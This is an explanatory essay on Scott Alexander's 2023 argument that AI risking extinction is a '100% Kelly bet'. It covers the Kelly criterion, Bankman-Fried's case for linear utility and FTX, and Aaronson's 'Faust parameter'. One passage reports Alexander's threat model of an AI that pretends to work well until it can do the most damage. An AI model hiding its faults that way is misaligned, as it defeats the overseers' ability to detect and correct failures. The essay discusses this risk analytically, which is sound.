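# "Kelly Bets On Civilization": Scott Alexander's argument that dangerous AI stakes everything on one bet

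## The Kelly rule and Sam Bankman-Fried's case for betting more

"Kelly Bets On Civilization" is a short essay that the psychiatrist and writer Scott Alexander published in March 2023 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He argues that society should gamble boldly on most new technologies, but should treat developing one that could destroy the world, such as advanced AI, as betting everything it has. He bases this on the Kelly rule, a formula for how much of one's money to put on a favourable bet.

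Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of a cryptocurrency exchange who is now in prison for fraud, made the best-known case for betting more than the Kelly rule allows. He was willing, at least in a thought experiment, to bet the whole Earth repeatedly. His disagreement with the rule starts from a much older puzzle about what a gamble is worth.

### Expected value and the St Petersburg game

The expected value of a gamble is the average of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A ticket that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of $50. Pearson (2022), in *The St. Petersburg Paradox (AKA How to Not Pull a FTX)*, traces the idea to 1654, when Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat used it to divide the pot fairly in an interrupted dice game.

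In 1713 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli described a game for which expected value gives an absurd answer. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If heads comes on the first toss, the player gets $1; on the second, $2; on the third, $4; and the prize keeps doubling. Each further toss is half as likely as the one before but pays twice as much, so every possible ending adds the same 50 cents to the expected value:

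(1/2 × $1) + (1/4 × $2) + (1/8 × $4) + … = $0.50 + $0.50 + $0.50 + …

The sum has no limit, so a player who cared only about expected value would pay any price for a ticket. Yet Pearson notes that people rarely offer more than about $10. The game is called the St Petersburg game, and people now also use the name loosely for any long run of double-or-nothing bets, where a huge average likewise comes from a tiny chance of an enormous prize.

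Daniel Bernoulli proposed a solution in 1738. He suggested that people want money for its usefulness, or utility, and that an extra dollar is worth less the more dollars one already has. More exactly, he took the value of a small gain to be inversely proportional to existing wealth. Adding up such gains produces logarithmic utility, on which every doubling of wealth is worth the same, so going from $1,000 to $2,000 is as good as going from $1 million to $2 million. With this utility, a player with $1,000 should pay only about $6 for the St Petersburg ticket, and a millionaire only about $11.

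Under logarithmic utility, losing everything counts as infinitely bad, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. No prize can make up for even a small risk of it. The alternative is linear utility, which values each extra unit of wealth or welfare as much as the last, so only expected value matters. Bernoulli himself did not think the logarithm fitted everybody. His example was a rich prisoner who needs another 2,000 ducats to buy his freedom and may sensibly take risks that would be foolish for a free man.

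### Kelly's derivation

J. L. Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, reached the logarithm by a different route. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), he looked for a practical meaning for Claude Shannon's measure of how much information a noisy channel carries. He imagined a gambler with a private wire that brings him the results of baseball games while he can still bet on them at even money. If the wire is always right, the gambler should bet all his money on every game, doubling it each time. If the wire is sometimes wrong, betting everything still gives the highest expected value, but a single wrong message wipes him out. If he keeps betting everything indefinitely, he will go broke "with probability one".

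Kelly therefore looked at a gambler who stakes a fixed fraction f of his current wealth on each bet. A win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses, his starting wealth has grown by a factor of

(1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L

Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Over a long run of bets the share of wins settles at the probability of winning, p, and the share of losses at 1 − p. So the average change in the logarithm of wealth per bet, which is the growth rate, settles at

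g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

(Kelly used logarithms to base two, which changes the units but not the best stake.) The slope of this curve is p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f). It is zero when p(1 − f) = (1 − p)(1 + f), and solving for f gives

f = 2p − 1

The curve bends downward throughout, so this is its highest point. If p is one half or less, the bettor should bet nothing. In the example from Alexander's essay, a coin wins 75% of the time, so the bettor should stake half of their wealth.

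Bets on a coin that wins 60% of the time show how far expected value and growth can diverge. The Kelly stake is 20% of the bettor's money. The table shows results for a bettor who starts with $100 and plays 100 rounds. "Typical" means the median result, with 60 wins and 40 losses.

| Stake per round | Average gain per round | Growth rate per round | Typical final wealth | Average final wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
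| 10% | 2% | 1.5% | $450 | $724 |
| 20% (Kelly) | 4% | 2.0% | $749 | $5,050 |
| 40% | 8% | −0.24% | $78 | $220,000 |
| 100% | 20% | minus infinity | $0 | $8.3 billion |

Doubling the stake from 20% to 40% doubles the average gain per round, but the typical bettor now slowly loses money. A win followed by a loss multiplies wealth by 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84, and wins don't outnumber losses by enough to make up for this. The average of $220,000 comes from a minority of very lucky runs. In the last row, the whole $8.3 billion average comes from one outcome, 100 wins in a row, which has about one chance in 15 billion trillion.

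Betting too little also means missing large gains. In the Stanford notes *The Kelly Criterion*, a player starts with $100 and bets on 300 tosses of this same coin. Flat bets of $1 would earn $60 on average, while a Kelly bettor would typically finish with about $42,000.

Kelly proved that in an endless game, a gambler who follows his rule will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead. He said the rule does not depend on how the gambler values money, and that the logarithm appears because it is the quantity that adds up over repeated bets. Daniel Bernoulli's logarithmic utility leads to the same stakes, but it is an assumption about how people value money. This difference matters for anyone who wants to reject the Kelly rule because they value money differently.

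Kelly himself stated the conditions for his proof. If the game stops after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler weighs a fortune against being broke. The gambler must also be able to reinvest his winnings and vary the size of his bets. Kelly gives the counterexample of a man whose wife lets him bet only one dollar a week. That man should take the bet with the highest expected value each time.

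Professional risk-takers tend to bet less than the Kelly formula gives, because they never know the true odds, and overestimating them would mean betting more than the amount that maximizes growth. Half the Kelly stake gives about three-quarters of the growth with a quarter of the variance, and Pearson had never heard of a real risk-taker betting more than that.

### Bankman-Fried's argument for larger bets

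Bankman-Fried argued for betting more than the Kelly rule recommends. He had founded the exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research, and he was a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to find out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. He explained his view in a Twitter thread on 10 December 2020. *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle* (Haghani and White, 2022) reproduces much of the thread.

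Bankman-Fried's example was a bet with a 10% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake. Someone with $100,000 who follows Kelly would bet about $10,000. He thought that reasonable for many people, but said he would bet more like $50,000, because his own utility function "isn't really logarithmic. It's closer to linear."

Pearson puts this stake well into "suicidal" territory, but its growth rate is still positive. For these odds the rate is 0.60 per round at a 10% stake and 0.23 at a 50% stake, and it turns negative only above roughly 62%. Someone who staked half his money every round would still get rich over a long enough run, though much more slowly than a Kelly bettor, and he would run a 35% chance of losing the first ten rounds and keeping a thousandth of what he had. Linear utility implies staking more than $50,000. A bettor who cared only about expected value would put in the full $100,000,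 for an average return of $100 million and a 90% chance of ending with nothing.

The thread also gave a better reason than mere taste for having nearly linear utility. Suppose the good that money does depends on the logarithm of all the money available for a purpose, and that this total is about a trillion dollars. One donor's fortune, W, is a tiny fraction of it, and for small W the logarithm of a trillion plus W is almost exactly a straight line in W. Such a donor should then care about little except expected value, even though the world as a whole has logarithmic utility. The math is correct, and it works because the trillion dollars are still there when the donor loses.

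Bankman-Fried made the point more broadly in interviews in 2022. He told Rob Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast that doing good has no diminishing returns: "more good is more good". In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, Constantin quotes another passage from that conversation, in which Bankman-Fried used the idea to explain why he started FTX when Alameda was already a success. He said that a person who wants at least a million dollars can stop there, but a person who cares about "the linear amount that you make" has no reason to stop. In an interview with the journalist Jacob Goldstein, he agreed that one should go very big even if the likely result is zero. Whether altruists should value outcomes linearly is disputed.

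Haghani and White, both investment managers, had never met anyone who made important financial decisions with close to zero risk aversion. They imagine an investment with a 1% chance of paying 10,000 times the stake and a 99% chance of paying nothing. They think most affluent people would invest between 0.1% and 1% of their wealth. The Kelly stake is just under 1%. Bankman-Fried's stated preferences imply investing 100%. Even someone who invested only 20% of their remaining wealth each time would have an 82% chance of losing 99% of their money after twenty such investments.

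Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, took the same position on a Tumblr blog that Pearson attributes to her. She wrote that most people avoid double-or-nothing bets because their utility is something like the logarithm of their wealth and they don't want to lose it all. She called such people "lame" and said that her blog "endorses double-or-nothing coin flips and high leverage". She presumably meant flips weighted in the bettor's favour, since a fair flip has no average gain.

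Bankman-Fried may also have made a plain mistake. Pearson reports a claim by the investment blogger Matt Hollerbach, who had discussed the subject with Bankman-Fried, that Bankman-Fried believed an all-in bet also maximises long-term growth. This is false in Kelly's sense of growth, as the last row of the table shows. But the argument from linear utility doesn't depend on this belief, because a bettor can accept all of Kelly's mathematics without trying to maximise the growth rate.

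### Doubling the Earth

The most quoted version of this attitude comes from an interview of 6 January 2022 with the economist Tyler Cowen, published as Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). Bankman-Fried had just confirmed that he was a fairly pure Benthamite utilitarian, someone who judges actions by the total welfare they produce. Cowen asked whether a Benthamite should be risk-neutral about social welfare, and Bankman-Fried said he felt "very strongly" that the answer was yes. Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

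Bankman-Fried first asked to assume that the two Earths lie in universes that do not interact. In a single universe, he explained, people from the first Earth might eventually have colonised the second planet, so a copy would not really double the value. He also wondered how anyone could know that the offer was genuine, but then agreed to "take the pure hypothetical". Cowen objected that repeated play would "St. Petersburg paradox you into nonexistence". Bankman-Fried replied that this was not necessarily so, and that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

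In the published transcript, Bankman-Fried never plainly says "yes" when asked whether he would keep playing again and again, although Haghani and White's version of the exchange has him saying "yeah" twice. He does not refuse to keep playing in either version. The only difficulty he admitted was with infinity. He told Cowen a little later that the mathematics works nicely while all the numbers are finite, but that nobody he knew of had thought about infinite value and come away satisfied.

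His answer follows from linear utility. Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02, so playing always has an expected value 2% higher than stopping. After ten rounds the expected value is 1.02^10, or 1.22 Earths. The chance that anything survives all ten is 0.51^10, which is 0.12%, or about 1 in 840, and in that case there are 1,024 Earths. If the player never stops, the probability of losing everything approaches 1, even though each round raises the expected value.

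A Kelly bettor with a 51% chance of winning would stake 2% a round, for a growth rate of only 0.02% per round. A typical player would need almost 3,500 rounds to double his holdings. But in Cowen's game the player must stake the whole Earth or decline. Staking everything (f = 1) gives a growth rate of minus infinity for any chance of winning below 100%, so the Kelly bettor would decline even at 99%.

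The argument about the trillion dollars doesn't justify betting the Earth, because it assumed a large stock of resources outside the bet. If the Earth is lost, nothing is left for another attempt. Bankman-Fried needed the stronger premise that welfare is linear, so that a second Earth is worth exactly as much as the first.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX failed in November 2022, ten months after the interview. According to the Associated Press report *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026), FTX's customers, investors and lenders were short by more than $11 billion. Customers accounted for about $8 billion of this. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison on 28 March 2024.

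At the sentencing, Kaplan described Bankman-Fried as a man "willing to flip a coin" over "the continued existence of life on earth", according to a live courtroom report reposted in Cowen (2024), *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*. Kaplan evidently thought this attitude revealed something about Bankman-Fried's character. He then described a separate wrong. Bankman-Fried knew that Alameda was spending customers' funds on risky investments, political contributions and property in the Bahamas, and "the funds were not his to use".

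A federal appeals court upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction on 12 June 2026. He had applied for a presidential pardon that same week, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026). In September he asked the US Supreme Court to review the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*. The Court has apparently not decided on that request as of early December 2026.

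Within days of FTX's collapse, some people saw it as vindicating the Kelly rule. Pearson wrote on 18 November 2022 that "Kelly won this round". Haghani and White thought that Bankman-Fried's indifference to risk perhaps explained his story better than anything else, but they added that they did not yet know the facts and that nothing in their analysis justified fraud. Their explanation may well be partly right, since a man who says he would risk everything for a small edge is more likely than most to run a company that way.

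The collapse, though, is almost no evidence about which of the two betting rules is better. Both rules concern a bettor's own stake, and neither justifies taking other people's deposits. On appeal, Bankman-Fried complained that the trial judge had excluded evidence that his investments were sound and that investors would eventually get their money back. ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026) quotes the appeals court's reply that he had defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money to Alameda, however strongly he believed he might return it. By that reasoning, he would have been just as guilty if all of Alameda's bets had won.

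Even an honest bankruptcy would not have settled much, because both Kelly and Bankman-Fried would have predicted it. Someone who maximises expected value with very large stakes expects to go broke most of the time, and accepts this for a small chance of an enormous win. Kelly and Bankman-Fried disagreed about whether that chance was worth the likely ruin, which no single bankruptcy can decide.

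## The essay of March 2023 and its arithmetic

Alexander was answering *Should GPT exist?*, a blog post of 22 February 2023 by Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist best known for his work on quantum computing. Aaronson was spending that year at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, looking for ways to make its models safer.

### The nuclear analogy and the Faust parameter

Microsoft had just released a chatbot, built on OpenAI's GPT, that told a New York Times reporter it loved him. Many people wrote to Aaronson that OpenAI and its rivals were risking the future of humanity. He noticed that two groups who usually despise each other both wanted generative AI shut down. One worried about bias, misinformation and corporate greed, the other about the destruction of all life on earth. He disagreed with both groups, "for now".

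His main reason was curiosity about the first non-human thing able to hold a conversation. He also thought the harm so far was small, since a hundred million people had signed up for ChatGPT and, as far as he knew, it had killed nobody. He feared that if safety advocates called every rude or wrong answer a dangerous failure, the public would stop listening before serious problems arrived. And a ban would need either government force, as in the War on Drugs, or lasting social pressure.

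He then gave an example he said he thought about constantly. The activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s felt sure they were saving the world from meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. He argued that they were instead destroying the human future, because they tied nuclear power up in bureaucracy and drove up its cost, which forced the world to rely more on fossil fuels and helped bring about today's climate crisis.

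Alexander's essay quotes this passage without its ending, in which Aaronson imagines that global warming might turn out to be the only thing preventing another ice age, so that the activists saved civilisation after all. Aaronson took the example as a reason to distrust anyone's detailed forecast about AI, whether hopeful or gloomy. Without the ending, the passage reads more like a simple warning against blocking frightening technologies, and Alexander responds to that version.

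In the same post, Aaronson introduced the "Faust parameter", the highest probability of existential catastrophe (human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects) that a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. His examples included the true quantum theory of gravity and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He confessed that his own Faust parameter "might be as high as 0.02", or 2%. His conclusion was to "hold our fire" until people learned more about the new technology.

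Some readers took Aaronson's 2% as his estimate of the danger. One commenter called his position inconsistent, arguing that nobody could reasonably put the chance of AI dooming humanity below about 30%. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, published on 6 March, the day before Alexander's essay, Aaronson explained that the 2%, his "Faust parameter", was the risk he would tolerate, and that he had not yet said how large he thought the risk was.

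His answer depended on the exact question. Even before AI, he had put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century much higher than 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change and other dangers. He also expected AI to be involved somehow in any future catastrophe, since it would be involved in everything. But he put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central part in human extinction at around 2%. He thought it about as likely, or perhaps likelier, that the race would play a central part in saving humanity. On balance, he favoured continuing AI research "with extreme caution".

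The two figures are equal more or less by accident. The Faust parameter is the highest risk of existential catastrophe a person would accept for a prize that is certain if humanity survives, and the AI race does not guarantee one. The case for proceeding depends more on the chance that the race saves humanity. If that is at least as likely as the race destroying humanity, stopping the race would not make extinction less likely overall.

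Aaronson gave a low estimate partly because he doubted that a system far more intelligent than people would keep pursuing a senseless goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. He thought this could happen but shouldn't be assumed, because education has tended to improve people's aims as well as their abilities. He was also uneasy about fearing a mind for its intelligence, and suspecting an AI of biding its time when it had always been friendly reminded him of how bullies and tyrants treat clever people.

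### What Alexander grants, and the inside view

Alexander's essay appeared on Astral Codex Ten on 7 March 2023. He accepts the point about nuclear power and adds two cases. He writes that ethics boards that review medical research have prevented a tiny number of deaths from bad experiments while delaying treatments that would have saved far more people. Environmental, cultural and other reviews of new housing were also supposed to prevent harm, but they made homes scarce, which raised rents and caused homelessness. Alexander regards this pattern as typical of the modern age and wants society to reject it.

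Alexander also thinks he and Aaronson do not really disagree, because he reads Aaronson's post as aimed at people who would ban chatbots for spreading misinformation or gaslighting their users. This is only partly right, since the post also rejected a shutdown over the risk of extinction, at least for now.

One commenter on Astral Codex Ten disputed Alexander's history, blaming the decline of nuclear power mainly on deregulated electricity markets, which made new plants hard to finance. Another objected to his claim that expanding nuclear power at full speed would have ended global warming, because cleaner electricity does little about emissions from transport, steelmaking or chemicals. The second objection is sound, but Alexander's argument only requires that more nuclear power would have done more good than harm, and coal's far higher death toll makes that plausible.

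If Alexander agrees about nuclear power, ethics boards and housing, he has to explain why AI is different. His first answer is that people may take the inside view, which judges a case by its own details, rather than the outside view, which judges it by how similar cases have usually turned out. He imagines Osama bin Laden opening a lab to make superviruses and defending it by arguing that exaggerated fear of progress has killed far more people than progress has. People may still object to the lab because of who runs it and what it makes.

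Alexander argues that AI differs from other technologies in how it could fail. Other technologies fail in predictable and limited ways. When a faulty aeroplane crashes, everyone can see the failure and engineers can look for the cause. A faulty AI might pretend to work well until it could do the most damage, and by then people might be running millions of copies. Learning from mistakes made aeroplanes safe, but it does not work if the mistakes stay hidden until it is too late. The same suspicion of a friendly machine had made Aaronson uneasy the day before.

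Alexander sees a weakness in this reply, because opponents of every technology have some story about why it is a special case. He therefore offers another argument, which he considers closer to his real objection.

### The casino coin

This second argument is the Kelly rule, which Alexander introduces with the essay's only sentence about FTX. He recalls that Kelly betting became briefly famous as something FTX had failed at, before people realised that FTX had failed at more basic things. He does not discuss Bankman-Fried's answer to Cowen about gambling with the Earth, which would have suited his theme, but a commenter on Astral Codex Ten supplied the exchange.

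Alexander warns readers that he is bad at maths and may have made mistakes. He imagines a casino with a single game, in which a player starts with $1,000 and can bet any amount, double or nothing, on one coin flip a day. The player is slightly psychic and guesses right 75% of the time, so each dollar staked returns $1.50 on average. Alexander asks how much the player should bet each day.

The table compares four answers. "Typical" wealth here is what the growth rate implies when the player wins exactly three-quarters of the flips.

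| Stake per flip | Average after 5 flips | Average after 50 flips | Typical after 50 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $1,002.50 | $1,025 | $1,025 |
| Half (Kelly) | $3,052 | $70 million | $693,000 |
| 90% | $6,410 | $117 billion | $9 |
| Everything | $7,594 | $638 billion | $0 |

Staking everything on each flip gives the highest average, but after only five flips there is a 76% chance that the player is broke. The chance of surviving 50 flips is 0.75^50, or about one in 1.8 million. A player who survived would own about $1.1 billion billion, far more money than exists. Alexander is therefore right that the whole average comes from a tiny fraction of the possibilities, and that the player has nothing in all the others.

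With a 75% coin, each flip multiplies the average by 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. One commenter thought the average should be no better than not playing, which would be true of a fair coin, where doubling the money exactly offsets halving the chance of still having any.

Alexander also gets the Kelly stake right at half. A player who follows it has about a 3% chance of ending 50 flips with less than the original $1,000, and the typical result is near $693,000. (No one can win exactly 37.5 flips. With 37 wins the player has about $400,000 and with 38 about $1.2 million.)

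Alexander mistakenly writes that betting $1 each time leaves an average of $1,008 after five flips. Each bet gains 50 cents on average, so the right figure is $1,002.50. He probably let a single dollar grow by 50% five times, which gives $7.59, and added that to the original $1,000. The error doesn't affect his argument, because a $1 stake is far too small either way.

The essay seems to have originally contained a more important slip. On the day it came out, two commenters on Astral Codex Ten quoted a parenthesis in which Alexander asked readers to assume "completely linear marginal utility of money". He presumably meant linear utility. But as one of the commenters pointed out, a player who values money that way should bet everything each time, which is the answer Alexander calls wrong. The later version of the essay lacks the parenthesis, so he apparently removed it.

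The deletion removed the contradiction but did not replace the old assumption with a new one. Alexander still describes staking everything as having the highest "average utility", which is a trace of the old assumption. He calculated average money, and the bet with the highest average money is guaranteed to have the highest average utility only if utility is linear in money.

### From the casino to civilisation

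Alexander takes a simpler lesson from the casino than the formula itself. He says one should never stake everything on a bet, however good it is, and he applies this to society. He considers science and technology great bets because their benefits are much larger than their harms, so he thinks society should take them whenever it would be risking much less than the whole world. Society will sometimes lose, and his examples of losses are leaded gasoline, the refrigerants that damaged the ozone layer, thalidomide (a drug for morning sickness that caused birth defects) and gain-of-function research on coronaviruses, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

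In that last example, Alexander assumes that such research caused the Covid-19 pandemic. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that the evidence for an origin in a Wuhan market was quite good. The other three examples are enough to make Alexander's point. Each did serious harm but left a society that could repair some of the damage and keep inventing things, much as a bettor who has lost half his money can still bet the rest.

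"Never bet everything" allows larger bets than Kelly's rule does. At the casino, a player who always stakes 90% never goes completely broke, but typically has $9 left after 50 flips. With these odds, any stake above about 84% shrinks a typical player's wealth over time. A technology that could kill half of humanity would be a stake of much less than 100%, but could still be far too large a bet.

Alexander extends the betting comparison to AI by writing, "Pursuing a technology that could destroy the world is betting 100%." The stake is what society would lose if the technology went wrong, however unlikely that is. Society would lose a region in a nuclear meltdown, but an AI that killed everyone would leave nobody to benefit from later inventions.

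People who fear AI much more than Alexander did have made a similar distinction. *Are you anti-technology?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book against building superintelligent AI, supports nuclear energy and medical trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It even defends London's coal-burning during industrialisation, despite the lung cancer it caused, because industry greatly raised living standards. But it calls superintelligent AI "a very unusual case".

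Alexander doesn't apply the Kelly rule so strictly that it forbids every such bet. He writes that every technology has some risk of destroying the world. Even the first vaccination had a minuscule chance of producing a pathogen that killed everybody, so a strict Kelly rule would have forbidden it. He also agrees with Aaronson that it would be depressing if nobody ever tried to build AI and humanity died of something else a century or two later.

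Alexander asks only that people treat these risks differently from others. He clearly accepts vaccination and rejects a 50% chance of extinction, but he doesn't say where between them the limit lies. The Faust parameter is such a limit, and Aaronson had proposed a value for it two weeks earlier.

### Ten technologies

Alexander ends by comparing two worlds. In one, people try ten technologies like nuclear power, each with a 50-50 chance of going well or badly. A handful of people probably die in accidents, and everyone else lives in safety and abundance. In the other, people try ten technologies like AI at the same odds. The chance that all ten go well and humanity enjoys unimaginable abundance is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024, which leaves a 1,023 in 1,024 chance that at least one goes badly and everyone dies.

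The arithmetic is correct. In both worlds the chance that at least one technology goes badly is 1,023 in 1,024, so they differ only in how much damage a failure does. The first world can have five failures out of ten and still be a good place to live, whereas the second would not survive one.

The 50% is an assumption that Alexander makes to keep the odds the same in the two worlds, and he offers no evidence that AI is that dangerous. If each technology has a probability r of killing everyone, the chance of surviving ten of them is (1 − r)^10, which changes enormously with r:

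| Risk from each technology | Chance of surviving one | Chance of surviving ten | Number of technologies that brings survival to 50% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 99% | 693 |
| 2% | 98% | 82% | 35 |
| 10% | 90% | 35% | 7 |
| 20% | 80% | 11% | 4 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 1 |

The 2% row uses Aaronson's estimate for the AI race. Ten such gambles would carry an 18% chance of extinction, slightly worse than one round of Russian roulette. Someone who accepts Aaronson's low figure still has a reason to worry about repeating such bets. But one gamble at 2% leaves a 98% chance of survival, and Alexander doesn't say what the other nine technologies would be.

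The calculation also assumes that the ten outcomes are independent, like separate coin flips. If the 50% instead reflects doubt about a single question whose answer is the same for all ten technologies, such as whether people can control machines more intelligent than themselves, then either all ten go well or all ten go badly. The chance of surviving all ten is then 50%, the same as for the first alone.

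## Does the Kelly rule support the conclusion?

The parenthesis about linear utility that Alexander deleted started an argument among his readers about what the Kelly rule assumes. Economists had argued about the same question for decades. Some readers said that the rule works only for people with logarithmic utility. Others replied that it assumes nothing about utility and only requires that the bettor want long-run growth, because the probability that a Kelly bettor ends up richer than a rival approaches 1 as the bets continue.

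### Growth or logarithmic utility

The economist Paul Samuelson was the best-known critic of the growth argument. In *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big* (1979), he accepted Kelly's mathematics and granted that a person who maximises the average logarithm of wealth will almost certainly "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk". But beating other people was not his aim. The probability of finishing ahead also doesn't measure how far ahead or behind a bettor finishes.

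In Alexander's casino, where the coin wins 75% of the time, the best stake depends on the player's attitude to risk. A player whose utility is the square root of wealth, which flattens more slowly than the logarithm, should stake 80% of their wealth on each flip. A more cautious player, whose utility is −1/wealth, should stake about 27%. Only logarithmic utility gives Kelly's 50%. These differences don't shrink in a longer game, because each player's best stake is the same with one flip left as with a thousand.

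In *The Importance of Unlikely Events*, Eden, Samuelson (Larry, not Paul) and Steiner (2026) studied such choices over very long horizons. They show that an investor with this kind of utility should act like a Kelly bettor who has the odds wrong. At Alexander's casino, the square-root player bets as if the coin won 90% of the time, and the cautious player as if it won 63%. Extreme runs of luck become rarer as the game goes on, but their effect on wealth grows, so they can still determine which stake is best. They take no position on whether people ought to care so much about unlikely events.

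The AI safety researcher Abram Demski went through the arguments for the rule one at a time in *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* (2021), a reply to SimonM's post *Kelly isn't (just) about logarithmic utility*. One argument is that the Kelly rule gives the best typical result. Demski imagines 100 tosses of a fair coin that returns three times the stake on heads. A player who starts with $100 and always bets half their money doubles it on heads and halves it on tails, so 50 heads leave them with $100. Judged by that result, the strategy is worthless. But 51 heads would leave $400 and 49 heads $25, an average of $212.50, and both results are nearly as likely as 50 heads.

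The physicist Ole Peters tried to derive the logarithm without any assumption about utility. In *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* (2011), he replaced the average over all possible outcomes with the growth rate that a single gambler experiences over time. Demski objected that Peters had assumed what he wanted to prove, because measuring growth as a ratio instead of a difference was "a sneaky way to take the logarithm".

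Demski accepted one argument for the Kelly rule that doesn't depend on logarithmic utility, which is that no other strategy beats it more than half the time. This holds only in the long run. On a single flip of Alexander's coin, someone who stakes 51% of their money beats a Kelly bettor three times out of four. The argument also matters only to people who want to be richer than somebody else, and humanity has no rival civilisation.

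Defenders of the rule have conceded much of this. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) called Samuelson's points "theoretically correct" but still recommended careful Kelly betting for many practical purposes. Ziemba simulated 1,000 investors who each made 700 bets with an average profit of 14%. The median Kelly investor turned $1,000 into about $17,000, and 166 investors multiplied their money more than a hundredfold. But 130 made no profit, and one finished with $18.

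Demski still considers the Kelly rule a decent rule of thumb because most people find Kelly's stakes sensible and all-in betting crazy, which suggests that their utility is closer to logarithmic than to linear. That seems right, and it makes the rule a good description of how most people feel about money. But it gives someone whose utility is linear no reason to change their mind.

### Linear utility for altruists

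Linear utility is easier to defend for altruists than for people who spend money on themselves. Someone who already has a car gains less from buying another, but saving a second life is as good as saving the first.

One reply is that charities have diminishing returns too. If a donor won the sums in Alexander's casino, the most effective charities would soon have all the money they could use. Bankman-Fried answered that one donor's fortune is tiny beside everyone else's, but this argument is weaker if donors hold similar investments and lose their money together. He also supposed in his thread that the world as a whole has logarithmic utility, which would be a reason not to play Cowen's game.

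He could still rely on the premise that twice as much welfare is twice as good. That view is coherent, though some people doubt that an exact copy of a happy life adds as much as the original. However, it doesn't imply that twice as much *wealth* is twice as good. A utilitarian can count everyone equally and still think that the tenth television adds very little to a life. Such a person might accept a large risk of extinction for more or longer lives, but refuse a much smaller risk for greater wealth.

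### Extinction as zero wealth

If civilisation does have logarithmic utility and extinction counts as zero wealth, the Kelly rule forbids any chance of extinction. Alexander made an exception for tiny risks like that of the first vaccination, but he can't use the rule to decide which risks are tiny enough. One billionth of minus infinity is still minus infinity, so a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction has the same expected utility as a 50% risk.

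A gambler can avoid risk by not betting, but humanity faces some risk of extinction from asteroids, pandemics and nuclear war whatever it does about AI. Every option, including a complete ban on AI, therefore scores minus infinity under the Kelly rule, so the rule couldn't favour even a technology that halved the total risk.

Treating extinction as zero also has a strange consequence if we measure outcomes by the number of people. On a logarithmic scale, a fall from eight billion people to one survivor is a loss of about 23 units, and the death of that survivor is an infinite loss. Many people think extinction would be far worse than a disaster with survivors, because it would also end the future, but hardly anyone would call the last death infinitely worse than all the others combined.

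### One bet or many

Defending the Kelly rule by appealing to growth avoids the infinity, but it also removes the ban on risking extinction. If one civilisation takes a single gamble with a 2% risk of extinction, and grows faster forever if it survives, while another refuses the gamble, the first ends up ahead with probability 98% and the second with probability 2%. Neither probability approaches 1, so Kelly's theorem doesn't favour either choice. The gamble gives the better median result, and would do so even with a 49% risk. Maximising logarithmic utility and maximising the median lead to the same stake in a long casino game, but to opposite choices about a single gamble with extinction.

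Alexander could reply that the point of avoiding ruin is to survive and bet again. This is a good reply when winning doesn't make the later bets more valuable. But for a gambler with linear utility, doubling their money today also doubles what they can stake on every later flip, so the prospect of later flips adds as much to the value of winning as to the harm of losing. They should bet everything even though they know many more flips are coming.

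If AI only made people rich sooner, success would bring some benefits forward, while failure would destroy the whole future. The longer that future would be, the less risk is worth taking. This assumes that humanity would survive without AI. One of Alexander's readers compared the case where it wouldn't to a gambler whom gangsters will kill unless he can buy a $2,000 plane ticket tonight. That gambler may sensibly bet all he has.

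Repeating a risk doesn't make it safe by averaging out the results, either. In *Risk and Uncertainty* (1963), Samuelson discussed a man who refused to risk $100 on one favourable coin toss but would accept a hundred such tosses, because he would then almost certainly come out ahead. Samuelson pointed out that the man could lose $10,000 over the hundred tosses. Extinction risks can't average out at all, because the first loss ends the series.

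So even if a 2% risk is acceptable once, the limit would have to keep falling with each new technology. A civilisation that accepted a 1% risk the first time, 0.5% the next and half as much each time after that would have a 98% chance of surviving all its gambles.

### A model with a threshold

We can say how much risk is acceptable only if we give extinction a finite value. *The A.I. Dilemma*, by Charles I. Jones (2023), a Stanford economist who studies long-run growth, does this. Jones presented it at Markus' Academy (2023), an online lecture series, on 26 May, less than three months after Alexander's essay, and a journal version followed in 2024. He imagines a utilitarian planner who maximises the expected sum of everyone's welfare. The planner is thus risk-neutral about welfare, as Bankman-Fried told Cowen a Benthamite should be.

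Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. In the logarithmic case, the yearly utility of a living person is

u(c) = ū + ln c

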